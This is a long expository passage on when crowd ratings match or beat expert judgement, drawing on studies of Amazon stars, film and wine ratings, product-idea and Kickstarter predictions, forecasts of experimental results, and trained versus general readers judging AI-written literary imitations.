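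Both results could be right, because expensive products on Amazon differ from cheap ones in more than price. Suppose that paying an extra $100 lowers buyers' ratings by 0.1 stars, but also gets them a better finish and quieter operation, which raise ratings by 0.3 stars and which Consumer Reports doesn't score. Amazon data would then show ratings rising by 0.2 stars per $100, while an experiment that changed only the price would show them falling by 0.1. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the higher ratings for expensive goods partly reflect real advantages that the tests missed.

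### Do the tests measure what buyers value?

Simonson made a broader version of this point in *Imperfect Progress*, one of three published commentaries on the study. He questioned the evidence and called the conclusions overstated. He argued that reviews often greatly improve people's ability to estimate quality, that shoppers decide for themselves how to combine reviews with other information, and that few shoppers consult Consumer Reports.

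In their reply, *Star wars* (2016), de Langhe and colleagues take Simonson to be asking whether objective performance matters, and they maintain that it does. Their participants seem to agree, since more than 70% said they used ratings and reviews to judge durability, reliability, safety and performance, the kinds of thing laboratories test. So even if stars measure satisfaction well, many shoppers use them to judge objective performance.

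Simonson's objection is stronger for some products than for others. A person who enjoys a pair of headphones knows much of what matters about them, and a laboratory that disagrees may be measuring the wrong thing. A parent can tell whether a car seat is easy to buckle but will almost certainly never learn how well it protects a child in a crash. Crash protection is a substantive matter that owners can't observe, so collecting more of their ratings doesn't help to measure it. The 57% figure is an average over both kinds of product.

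His claim that reviews often greatly improve estimates of quality is hard to reconcile with the Amazon averages, at least if quality means performance in tests. Choosing by average rating picked the better product 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, and price, which is displayed beside the stars, was a better guide. Unlike relying on the stars, though, relying on price means paying more.

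Winer and Fader argued that De Langhe and colleagues' results were neither insightful nor important. The researchers replied that the critics had misunderstood their goal. Their main claim was that people trust average ratings much more than they should, which a low correlation alone wouldn't show. Kozinets objected that the study covered only a small part of what consumers experience, and De Langhe and colleagues agreed.

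An average rating may not help buyers who want different things, even if everyone rates honestly. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) tested this in an online experiment with artificial markets. When all participants ranked the products the same way, ratings helped them choose and raised their earnings. When participants were split into two types with different tastes, ratings did not change average earnings but shifted money towards whichever type the early ratings happened to favour. Showing people only the ratings from their own type restored the benefit.

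*Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) replicated the poor match between star ratings and test scores. The German press coverage listed in *Reaching for the Stars* (Köcher, 2019) concerns marks from Stiftung Warentest, a German testing organisation. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of how Consumer Reports scores products.

Köcher and Köcher also studied whether the match between stars and test scores changes as a product ages, and which of the two better predicts sales. Age could strengthen the match, because older products have had time to collect more ratings, which reduces noise. It could also weaken the match, because early ratings may date from when the competition was worse. Stars could predict sales very well simply because shoppers see them before buying and follow them, so sales are a poor test of which measure is more accurate.

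### Strict reviewers and good products

Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, argue that reviewers of different products have different standards. Experienced buyers choose better products, become used to high quality and then rate more strictly. Better products therefore face stricter reviewers, which lowers their average ratings.

*Research* (2025), a shorter article for managers, gives the example of a professional camera that underwhelms the photographers who buy it, while a cheaper one delights amateurs. In the invented numbers below, experienced buyers give either camera one star less than novices would.

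| | Professional camera | Basic camera |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' rating | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Experienced buyers' rating | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Share of raters who are experienced | 80% | 10% |
| **Published average** | **4.0** | **4.3** |

Both groups rate the professional camera 0.4 stars higher, yet its published average is 0.3 stars lower. If experienced buyers are stricter by d stars, and they make up a share p₁ of the better product's raters and p₂ of the worse one's, the order reverses when

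d × (p₁ − p₂) > the true difference in rating

Here the left side is 1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.7, which is more than 0.4. The offset between the two groups of buyers distorts the ranking because the two cameras have different mixes of raters.

To rule out price as the cause, Bondi and colleagues studied films, which cost about the same to watch whether they are good or bad. Their IMDb data covered more than 9,000 films and included separate averages for the 1,000 users who had rated the most titles. They also had 15 million individual ratings from MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. Among similar films, those with an award or nomination received over 5% more ratings from the top 1,000 users. These users also rated 98% of the films lower than the average user did.

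The researchers corrected for this by comparing each MovieLens user's ratings with the average ratings of the same films. They raised the scores of strict users, lowered those of lenient ones, recalculated the films' averages and repeated the process until the numbers stabilized.

One round of correction isn't enough for the cameras. If each camera has 100 ratings, experienced buyers look only half a star stricter than novices in the first comparison, because their own low marks have pulled down the professional camera's average. Correcting for that half star puts the professional camera narrowly ahead, at 4.18 to 4.12. Repeating the comparison with the corrected averages reveals more of the strictness, and further rounds widen the lead to its true value of 0.4.

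The method works only if some people have rated both kinds of product. If only professionals bought the first camera and only novices the second, no calculation could show whether the first camera's low ratings came from strict reviewers or poor quality. Film fans rate hundreds of titles, but most parents buy one or two car seats, so the correction should work better for films than for many products on Amazon.

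For films, correcting for raters' strictness reversed the order in more than 8% of comparisons and brought the ratings closer to awards and nominations. Strictness therefore causes real but limited error, since over 90% of pairs may already have been in the right order. Juries and academies decide the awards, so a closer match shows better agreement with experts, but does not necessarily make the ratings a better guide to what most viewers will enjoy.

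Bondi and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains part of the divide between critics and audiences. The top 1,000 users and average users liked mostly the same films, but the top users rated nearly all of them lower. Heavy users of a film site are only quasi-experts, though, and critics may differ from audiences in other ways. Plucker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between site users' average ratings and critics' ratings. Correcting the users' averages for strictness might raise that correlation, but nobody has shown by how much.

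### What an assigned panel would change

If a researcher recruited ordinary people, gave them the products and had all of them rate every one, some of these problems would disappear.

| Problem | With an assigned crowd panel |
|---|---|
| Fans are likelier to buy | Removed |
| People with moderate opinions stay silent | Removed, if everyone completes the ratings |
| Better products face stricter reviewers | Removed, because every product has the same raters |
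| Too few ratings | Removed, if the researcher recruits enough people |
| Copying earlier ratings | Removed, if raters can't see them |
| Price and brand sway ratings | Kept, unless the researcher hides them |
| Expectations differ between products | Kept, especially if each person rates only one product |
| Owners can't observe safety or durability | Kept, and possibly made worse |

Meister and Reinholtz (2022), in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, show how strongly expectations can affect ratings even without selection. Their "products" were two versions of an online job in which workers counted the zeros in ten grids. In both versions, workers had a 90% chance of earning 5 cents per correct answer. Otherwise they earned 25 cents in the better version and 4 cents in the worse one, so the better job paid an average of 7 cents per correct answer and the worse one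 4.9.

The researchers randomly assigned 201 people to one of two jobs. Most people in both groups earned 5 cents, but they could have earned 25 cents in the better job and only 4 cents in the worse one. The better job averaged 3.73 stars and the worse one 4.44.

They then let new workers choose a job. Only 4.3% of those who saw just the pay details chose the worse one, compared with 92.3% of those who saw just the star ratings and 15.1% of those who saw both. Even among workers who had seen both pay schemes before choosing, those who did the worse job rated it higher, at 4.78 stars against 3.91.

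A panel whose members try several products side by side would probably do better than ordinary buyers, who rarely have a common standard of comparison. In Nieman Reports' *Consumer Retorts*, Consumer Reports points out that someone reviewing a dishwasher typically knows only the new machine and the one it replaced. One Amazon reviewer praised the quality of a model that ranked at the bottom of the 207 machines Consumer Reports had rated.

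Assigning products to a panel also has drawbacks. The panel includes people who would never buy the item, and their opinions may be of little use to those who might. A fan of experimental opera learns more from other fans' reviews than from the average rating of a whole town. Panel members may also have a product for only an hour, while owners find out whether its motor lasts a year.

If several owners out of hundreds report the same fault, readers can estimate roughly how often it occurs, which they can't do from a single test score. The estimate will probably be too high, because people with a complaint are more likely to post. For the first kettle above, 20% of the posted ratings were one star, but only 10% of its buyers were that unhappy.

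## When a crowd outperforms a small expert panel

Laboratory tests provided a standard for star ratings that was independent of both shoppers and critics. Sales, the outcomes of funded projects, a person's own enjoyment and experimental results can do the same for other judgements. A crowd can beat an expert panel on any of these measures, but not when the experts' own consensus counts as the right answer.

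A crowd can outperform a small expert panel because it is larger, so more of its random error cancels. It can also do better because its members resemble the people whose behaviour the ratings are judged against. Suppose many shoppers prefer brightly coloured gadgets, and so does the crowd. This preference is a shared error if the ratings are compared with laboratory tests, but not if they are compared with sales, because the colour helps sell the gadgets. An expert who has learned to ignore colour will misjudge those sales.

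A crowd may outperform a small expert panel because it is larger or because its members resemble the public whose ratings matter. If size is the reason, a larger panel of experts might do as well, though it would cost more. If resemblance is the reason, adding experts won't help, and the panel has to be drawn from that public. Comparing panels of equal size would show which explanation is right, but researchers often compare the panels people use in practice, a few experts and a large crowd.

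### Which household gadgets will sell

The company Quirky ran weekly public contests for household product ideas, which drew more than 100 entries. It developed the best ideas and sold the products in its own store. Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, tested whether ratings of the original descriptions could predict how well 160 of these products sold. They recruited a panel of consumers and a panel of marketing and product development professionals, none of whom knew the products. According to Bettencourt (2017), in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, the consumers rated how likely they were to buy each product, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), without seeing a price. The experts rated how many units they expected each product to sell on a ten-point scale.

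The consumers' ratings predicted sales better than the experts' ratings did. An idea whose average consumer rating was one standard deviation higher sold about 50% more. The link between ratings and sales was stronger for products that had been on sale longer.

Bettencourt gives the standard deviation as 0.0841 points on the five-point scale, which looks too small. If individual answers vary by about one point, averages of 100 answers would vary by about 0.1 by chance, even if consumers liked every idea equally. The figure may come from rescaled ratings, in which case the 50% would still be valid.

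Accounts differ on how badly the experts did. Kornish told Morwood, who works for the research firm Ideas To Go, that the seven experts disagreed with one another and that their ratings did not predict success, while ratings from about 100 consumers per idea did. Bettencourt reports that the experts' ratings predicted sales to some extent, but less well than the consumers' ratings. The experts' ratings were poor predictors of the number of units sold, which the researchers had asked the experts to estimate. Bettencourt's account is probably the better guide because it describes the published article, whereas Morwood interviewed Kornish while the study was under way.

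Kornish's argument that experts who disagree can't be expected to predict anything applies only when there are few of them. The students who rated short stories hardly agreed with one another, yet the average of all 106 students' ratings was highly reliable. The Quirky consumers may have disagreed as much as the experts did, but there were many more of them, so averaging their ratings cancelled out more of the noise.

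The formula for how a crowd's correlation with a yardstick grows as raters are added shows how much this could matter. In the invented example below, the ratings of any two members of the same panel correlate at 0.1, and a single expert predicts sales slightly better than a single consumer.

| Correlation with sales | 1 rater | 7 raters | 20 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
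| Experts | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Here 100 consumers beat seven experts, although the experts would win at any equal panel size, so the result can't show that consumers are better judges. Kornish and Ulrich also found that samples of only 20 consumers gave reliable predictions, but that is still about three times the number of experts. For a company, it may not matter whether consumers win through better judgement or greater numbers, since 20 consumers are easier to recruit than seven experienced professionals.

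The consumers probably also did better because they resembled the people who make up the market. They only had to report on themselves, so their answers were a small opinion poll of that market, while the experts had to imagine what other people would buy. The two panels therefore differed in the question they answered as well as in their expertise, and asking both panels both questions would show which difference mattered.

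The choice of products may also have put the experts at a disadvantage, because all 160 ideas had already won one of Quirky's contests. If the company chose winners much as the experts would have, it had already removed most of the ideas they would have rated poorly, leaving them only small differences in quality to judge. The University of Colorado's summary of *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* acknowledges problems with selection and measurement error, but reports that the link between ideas and sales was still detectable.

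Neither panel could have predicted sales very closely from a description. Ratings of the raw ideas predicted consumers' intention to buy the finished products better than that intention predicted actual sales. Much of a product's success evidently depended on other things, perhaps including how heavily Quirky promoted it. Sales also aren't the same as quality, since buyers' star ratings predict Consumer Reports scores poorly.

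### Longer descriptions

Consumers also share errors when they rate ideas. In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) examined nine sets of product ideas, including 248 for new cake frostings and a random sample of 100 Quirky entries from Kornish and Ulrich. In all nine, crowds rated ideas with longer descriptions as more creative, with an overall correlation of 0.34 between length and rated creativity.

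The researchers' experiments confirmed that extra length raises the ratings even when it doesn't change the substance of the idea. Their best explanation is that a longer description makes an idea seem more complex, and so more novel, and that the effort of reading it adds to that impression. More text can also make a product seem more useful, which could raise ratings because people generally think of creative ideas as both novel and useful.

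More raters would not remove this error. About 55 people rated each of the 100 Quirky ideas for creativity, and hundreds more would presumably also have favoured the ones with longer descriptions. Kornish and Jones recommend making all descriptions the same length or allowing for length in the analysis.

The problem is smaller when people rate whether they would buy the product. Length correlated with those ratings at 0.14, accounting for about 2% of their variation, compared with 12% of the variation in creativity ratings. Length may help less here because novelty can put buyers off. A company that wants to predict sales therefore has another reason to ask consumers whether they would buy the product.

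### Which plays deserve money

On Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects they would like to see, and a project receives the money only if the pledges reach its target. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared the crowd's decisions on proposed theatre projects with those of a panel of national experts. They chose theatre because they thought the tastes of crowds and experts might differ greatly there.

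The crowd's and the experts' funding decisions agreed significantly. When they differed, it was far more often because the crowd would fund a project that the experts might not.

A difference in funding thresholds alone could produce disagreements in one direction. Suppose the crowd and the experts rank 100 projects identically, but the crowd funds the best 60 and the experts the best 40. They agree on 80 projects, and the crowd alone funds the other 20. A group with more money to give can afford a lower threshold.

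Kickstarter also has no way to vote against a project. If 10,000 people see a proposal for an experimental play and 2% of them pledge $50 each, it raises $10,000, whatever the other 98% think. A panel that averaged its members' marks might rank the same play near the bottom. The crowd's decision therefore depends on whether a project has enough enthusiasts, which is a sensible test for a play that only needs to fill a small theatre.

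Mollick and Nanda compared projects that only the crowd supported with projects that both the crowd and the experts supported, to see whether the crowd had been too generous. They found no quantitative or qualitative differences in the projects' outcomes. This suggests that the experts would have turned down projects as successful as the ones they liked.

The comparison is less informative about the projects that the crowd rejected. A play that experts loved but the crowd on Kickstarter didn't fund may never have reached the stage, leaving no outcome to compare. The experts could have been right about many such plays. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that none exists, especially if the outcomes are hard to measure.

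The crowd had both of its possible advantages, since a successful campaign can have hundreds of backers and they are the kind of people who might buy tickets. Backers also help bring about the success they predict, because a play with 200 backers starts with money and part of an audience, neither of which comes from an expert's good opinion. They can usually see how much others have already pledged, so they don't judge independently.

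Mollick and Nanda conclude that crowdfunding can complement expert decisions by giving projects a second chance. If experts reject 40% of good projects and the crowd independently rejects 30%, both will reject 12%. The actual share would be higher because experts and the crowd tend to agree. Bad projects also get a second chance. If experts accept 20% of them and the crowd independently accepts 30%, at least one will fund 44%. The similar outcomes of the two groups of projects suggest that the harm from this was modest in theatre.

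### What one person will enjoy

Sales and pledges reflect the combined tastes of many people, but someone choosing a film mainly wants to know whether they will like it. Müller-Trede and colleagues tested predictions of individual enjoyment in two laboratory studies, described in IESE Insight's *Taste Test*. In the first, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the second, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, and watched and rated them a week later. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgements helped predict what a given person would enjoy.

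In the model in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, the gain from consulting a crowd depends on three things. *Taste discrimination* is, roughly, how clearly people distinguish what they will enjoy from what they won't. Someone who expects to like every film about equally has little advice to give but can gain a lot from other people's advice. *Similarity* is how closely the crowd's preferences match those of the person it advises. *Diversity* is how much crowd members differ from one another, which allows their errors to cancel.

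The formula for a growing crowd shows, in simplified form, how similarity and diversity interact. Advisers' ratings are now compared with one person's enjoyment, and each adviser's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with it. The correlation between any two advisers is 0.6 in a crowd that thinks alike and 0.2 in a more diverse one.

| Number of advisers | Correlation with the person's enjoyment, similar advisers | Diverse advisers |
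|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Five diverse advisers do as well as a single friend whose taste correlates with the person's own at 0.5. Having more advisers can make up for their tastes being less similar to the person's, but only if they don't all make the same errors. Most of the gain comes from the first advisers added. IESE Insight reports that 10 to 15 opinions may be about the best number for a small crowd with a good balance of similarity and diversity.

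The right crowd also depends on how well the person seeking advice knows the subject. Almost anybody's opinion of a jazz record can help someone who has hardly heard any jazz. Experienced jazz listeners can already predict much of their own reaction, so only the opinions of people with similar tastes add anything useful.

### Bordeaux critics and keen amateurs

Diversity among advisers helps only if their ratings also help predict the person's taste. In *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), professional wine critics were less diverse than amateurs but gave better advice. The researchers combined ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines, counting each vintage separately, from 14 critics or wine publications and 120 users of Vivino, a wine-rating service. They adjusted for how high each person's ratings were and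 how widely they varied.

Two critics' ratings had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.27 for two amateurs. The correlation between a critic and an amateur was 0.36, so a typical amateur agreed more with a critic than with another amateur.

The amateurs did have some common taste, but their individual ratings were much noisier than the critics'. Correcting the 0.36 for noise in both groups gives 0.36 / √(0.60 × 0.27), or about 0.89. With unlimited numbers of similar critics and amateurs, the two groups' average ratings would have ranked the wines in much the same way. For students and poets judging short poems, the corresponding figure was only about 0.25.

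Analytis and colleagues tested the value of advice by simulating a recommendation system. They repeatedly hid ten of a person's ratings and used the rest to find the advisers with the most similar tastes. They averaged those advisers' ratings, giving more weight to the closest matches, and checked how often the result predicted which of two wines with hidden ratings the person preferred.

For the average amateur, a system that consulted only critics was right over three percentage points more often than one that consulted only amateurs, regardless of the number of advisers. Even the single most similar critic beat a group of similar amateurs by more than one percentage point. With at least five advisers, combining both groups gave slightly better predictions than using critics alone. Some people, however, got the best advice from other amateurs.

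The critics may have had an advantage because few amateurs had rated each wine. The formula for a growing crowd gives these rough predictions if we use the average correlations and ignore the extra weight the system gives to similar advisers.

| | Critics | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of wines each had rated | 53.3% | 4.7% |
| Average number of ratings per wine | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Predicted correlation with an amateur's taste: one adviser | 0.36 | 0.27 |
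| Seven critics or six amateurs | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited advisers | 0.46 | 0.52 |

By this calculation, eight amateurs would match seven critics, and 11 would match any number of critics. The data had fewer than six amateur ratings per wine on average, so the crowd was too small to benefit from its diversity.

Analytis and colleagues found a larger difference between seven critics and six amateurs than predicted. Sparse ratings probably explain some of the gap, because they make it hard to find people with similar tastes. If everyone had chosen wines at random, two amateurs would have rated only about four of the same wines, while a critic and an amateur would have shared about 50. Two amateurs who seem to agree perfectly on a handful of wines may disagree about the next one.

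A film study by Amatriain and colleagues, which Analytis and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. In that study, a large database of ratings from thousands of amateurs gave slightly better recommendations than a selection of critics. Analytis and colleagues point out that almost anyone can watch many films, whereas tasting many fine wines is expensive. Amateur wine drinkers therefore get less practice and leave fewer ratings for others to use.

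Each amateur in the Bordeaux study had rated more than 50 of the wines, which made them closer to quasi-experts than to typical drinkers. Critics might be worse guides for someone who buys one bottle of Bordeaux a year. The critics also knew which wines they were drinking. In earlier blind tastings, wine experts' ratings correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5, so some of the agreement in the Bordeaux study may come from the reputation of the estates.

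Reputation may have influenced the amateurs too. The critics' scores came from early tastings of each vintage, so amateurs could have read them before opening a bottle. If they did, the critics partly shaped the opinions that their scores seemed to predict. The scores would still help people guess what rating they will post on Vivino, but might be less useful for predicting which wine they would prefer in a blind tasting.

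### Which incentives make people work harder

Forecasts of experimental results can be checked against a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked experts and non-experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on motivation. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Different groups received different encouragement, such as a bonus payment, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores.

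The forecasters saw the average scores for three of these treatments and predicted the other 15. The experts were 208 academics, mostly in behavioural economics and related fields. The non-experts included 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers who had not taken part in the main experiment.

A typical expert's forecasts missed the true averages by 169 points, about 8% of the average score. Larger panels had smaller errors, which closely followed the model of shared and random error. The last column uses that model, with the two unknown quantities chosen to match the figures for one expert and for all 208.

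| Experts in panel | Average miss | Miss predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 | 112 |
| 20 | 99 | 98 |
| 208 | 93 | 93 |

The experts' errors would level off at about 92 points, so adding experts to a panel of 20 would barely reduce them. This estimate is rough because the model describes squared errors and the table reports absolute ones, but it shows that experts also share errors.

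The experts' forecasts had lower absolute error than the non-experts'. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the experts, MBA students clearly less accurate, and online workers much less accurate. The average of the online workers' forecasts was still less accurate than the experts' forecasts.

The comparison changed when DellaVigna and Pope judged forecasters on how well they ranked the treatments. Individual experts and non-experts did about equally well, with an average rank correlation of about 0.4 between their forecasts and the results. Averaging each group's forecasts raised the correlation to 0.83 for experts and 0.95 for online workers.

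The online workers generally expected too little effort. A quarter of them placed the average of the 15 treatments at least 200 points too low, while almost none of the experts were that far off. This general underestimate raised the workers' absolute errors but didn't affect how they ranked the treatments.

The workers may have ranked the treatments better than the experts because their errors were more diverse. Individual workers were about as good at ranking as individual experts, and when individuals are equally accurate, the group whose members differ more from one another gains more from averaging. Group size doesn't explain the result, because both groups were large enough for most random error to cancel. The difference could also be luck, since there were only 15 treatments. The MBA students' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.71, below the experts', so non-experts don't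 always rank better.

The workers' similarity to the people in the experiment is not an obvious explanation either. Both groups came from the same website, and many of the workers had tried the task themselves, yet they misjudged how hard people would work. Experts were no more accurate if they had experience with the website, were more senior or had published on the topic. PhD students forecast at least as accurately as the academics.

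The right measure of accuracy depends on the decision. A manager choosing the most effective form of encouragement needs the correct ranking, and a cheap online crowd would have provided it at least as well as the academic experts. The experts would have been more useful to a manager budgeting for bonuses, who needs to know how much work people will do. The Quirky consumers had the easier task because their ratings only had to put ideas in order, not predict how many units each would sell.

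Researchers can also correct an offset if they have some true results. The forecasters in this study saw three results before they began, which evidently wasn't enough to correct the online workers' expectations. If a researcher instead asked the workers to guess those results before revealing them, their average error would estimate the offset. Subtracting it from the remaining forecasts should make them more accurate, provided the offset is similar across treatments.

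## Readers and trained writers judging AI-written prose

Researchers can check a forecast of how hard people will work against what those people did, but they have no such result for checking judgements of prose. They can, however, have a model and a person write the same scene, then show both versions to general readers and trained writers without revealing which is which, so that neither group can rely on a price, a famous name or other people's ratings. They can also change how the model writes and repeat the comparison. If the gap between the two groups' judgements changes, whatever changed in the text is a clue to the gap's cause.

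### Imitations of 50 authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each imitation, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the scene. The researchers gave the same instructions to three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). They then matched each human excerpt with an AI excerpt of the same scene, making 150 pairs.

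The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on the author's complete works except the passages that the writers had imitated. Each model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author, making another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates, all paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. For *writing quality*, they chose the better-written excerpt. For *stylistic fidelity*, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style and voice. The readers made 10,920 judgements in all.

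| | Trained readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Gap in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) | 30 points |
| Fidelity, prompted AI | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 22 points |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) | 12 points |
| Fidelity, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 6 points |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After the AI was fine-tuned, trained readers chose its excerpt for quality 57.8% of the time, so the odds of choosing it were 0.578/0.422, or 1.37. The odds of choosing the human excerpt were 0.422/0.578, or 0.73. Dividing 1.37 by 0.73 gives an odds ratio of about 1.87. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human excerpts.

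Because one excerpt in every pair must win, this odds ratio is the square of the plain odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. The following formula turns it back into a share:

share choosing AI = √OR / (1 + √OR)

Trained readers chose the prompted AI excerpt 27% of the time and the human excerpt about two and a half times as often, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. The reported 0.13 is an odds ratio, and reading it as plain odds would wrongly suggest that trained readers chose AI 12% of the time.

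Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference in favour of AI writing, but general readers still favoured it by a wider margin. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, especially for quality.

### The gap depends on the model

The averages for prompted AI hide large differences between the three models. These are the shares of readers who chose the AI excerpt for quality:

| AI text | Trained readers | General readers | Gap |
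|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 43 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 31 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

Since the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, the fairest comparison is between its two versions. The gap between trained and general readers shrank from 43 points to 12, mostly because trained readers chose the fine-tuned version about 38 points more often than the original. General readers chose it 8 points more often.

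Switching models made almost as much difference as fine-tuning. The 95% confidence interval for trained readers judging Claude runs from 33% to 54%, so they may have had no real preference for the human writers over Claude. The two groups disagreed only modestly about Claude but much more about GPT-4o, so a researcher who tested just one model would have reported a gap that depended on which one they chose. All three models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the gap may be different for today's prompted AI prose.

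The researchers also ran the fine-tuned excerpts through ordinary GPT-4o to fix grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies, and generated a new excerpt when one left out part of the scene. Some of the improvement may come from this tidying. The human writers were imitating other authors, which may not be what they do best. Readers who prefer an AI imitation of Han Kang to a student's imitation might still prefer Han Kang's own writing to either.

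Short excerpts may favour AI too, because 450 words leave little room for a plot to stop making sense or a mannerism to become tiresome. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers compared human and AI translations of book excerpts of about 8,000 words. Overall they preferred the human translations, though they struggled to tell which was which and often found the AI versions readable. Sometimes they preferred the AI version. Only two people read each book, and a translator starts from a finished story, so the study is only a rough check on the results for short excerpts, but it suggests that keen readers without professional training can prefer human work when they read longer passages.

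### Clichés as a cue

In Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz, an unfaithful man clings to shared memories "like a life raft in a sea of your own making". All three trained readers thought the human imitation was closer to Díaz, and they criticized the AI version for overwrought metaphors or sentimentality.

To find out how much such phrases mattered, Chakrabarty and colleagues first used Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among prompted pairs, trained readers were much less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores. This finding adds little by itself, because Pangram separated the human and prompted AI excerpts almost perfectly, making a high score nearly equivalent to AI authorship. The trained readers' odds ratio was 0.13 for both high scores and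 prompted AI.

The researchers then measured *cliché density*, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. An AI model listed possible clichés, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and a phrase counted only if both accepted it. Cliché density correlated with the Pangram score at 0.60.

In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram scores and trained readers' choices. All three textual features in the analysis together accounted for 25.4%. Clichés therefore seem to explain about a sixth of the trained readers' dislike of prompted AI prose, and roughly three-quarters came from things the researchers didn't measure, perhaps including heavy-handed explanation.

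After fine-tuning, the share explained by clichés fell to 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero. Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so trained readers had hardly any recognisable AI prose to dislike. The drop therefore doesn't mean that they had become more tolerant of clichés.

General readers didn't mark down recognisable AI prose. In the prompted pairs, their estimated chance of choosing an excerpt for quality rose from 44% at a Pangram AI-detection score of 0.1 to 56% at 0.9. Either they didn't notice the clichés or they didn't mind them. Removing only the clichés from AI excerpts would better test how much they matter, because fine-tuning changed the vocabulary, rhythm and tone all at once.

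### An earlier count of the same experiment

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that fine-tuning the AI almost eliminated the gap between how often trained judges and general readers preferred human writing. With prompted AI, trained judges preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs and general readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the figures were 37.8% and 31.1%, a gap of 6.7 points. For stylistic fidelity, the gap went from 19.3 points to −1.1, so trained judges preferred the human excerpt slightly less often than general readers did.

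The two papers are not independent evidence. Both describe 28 trained judges from the same programmes, the same 50 authors and models, and the same numbers of pairs, and they report the same level of agreement among the trained judges. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also cite the other paper for an analysis of a larger dataset, and their 131 general readers are probably an early subset of its 516.

The two papers report different gaps partly because they count judgements differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used the majority verdict on each pair, from three trained judges or five general readers. When judges split two to one, the pair counts entirely for the winner, which exaggerates the group's leaning. Trained judges chose the human excerpt over prompted AI in 73% of individual judgements but 82.7% of majority verdicts.

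The number of general readers also matters. With 90 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.7-point gap runs from roughly −7 to 21 points, which easily includes the 12-point gap in the larger sample. In that larger sample, which is the better guide, fine-tuning more than halved the gap in quality judgements but did not eliminate it.

### Readers grouped by what they reward

Other comparisons of AI and human writing have reached opposite conclusions. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that differences between readers explained this. They reanalysed five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They used software to measure 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, changes in mood and how predictable the wording was.

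For each reader, the researchers took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and trained a statistical model to predict which story the reader preferred from the differences between the stories' features. The features most useful for this prediction became that reader's profile. A clustering program then divided the profiles into two groups without information about who was an expert.

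One group of readers, whom the researchers call "surface-focused", were mostly non-experts. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability best predicted their choices. The other group, the "holistic" readers, were mostly experts, and their choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood.

The profiles show which features matter to a reader, but not whether the reader wants more or less of them. To find out, Marco and colleagues looked at the texts each group tended to favour. In the dataset where non-experts often preferred AI texts, those texts had longer sentences and a wider vocabulary than the human ones, yet scored as easier to read. The human texts that experts favoured were less cheerful, varied more in emotion and had less predictable links between sentences.

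The share of comparisons in which readers favoured AI varied enormously between datasets:

| Readers | Human texts | Share favouring AI |
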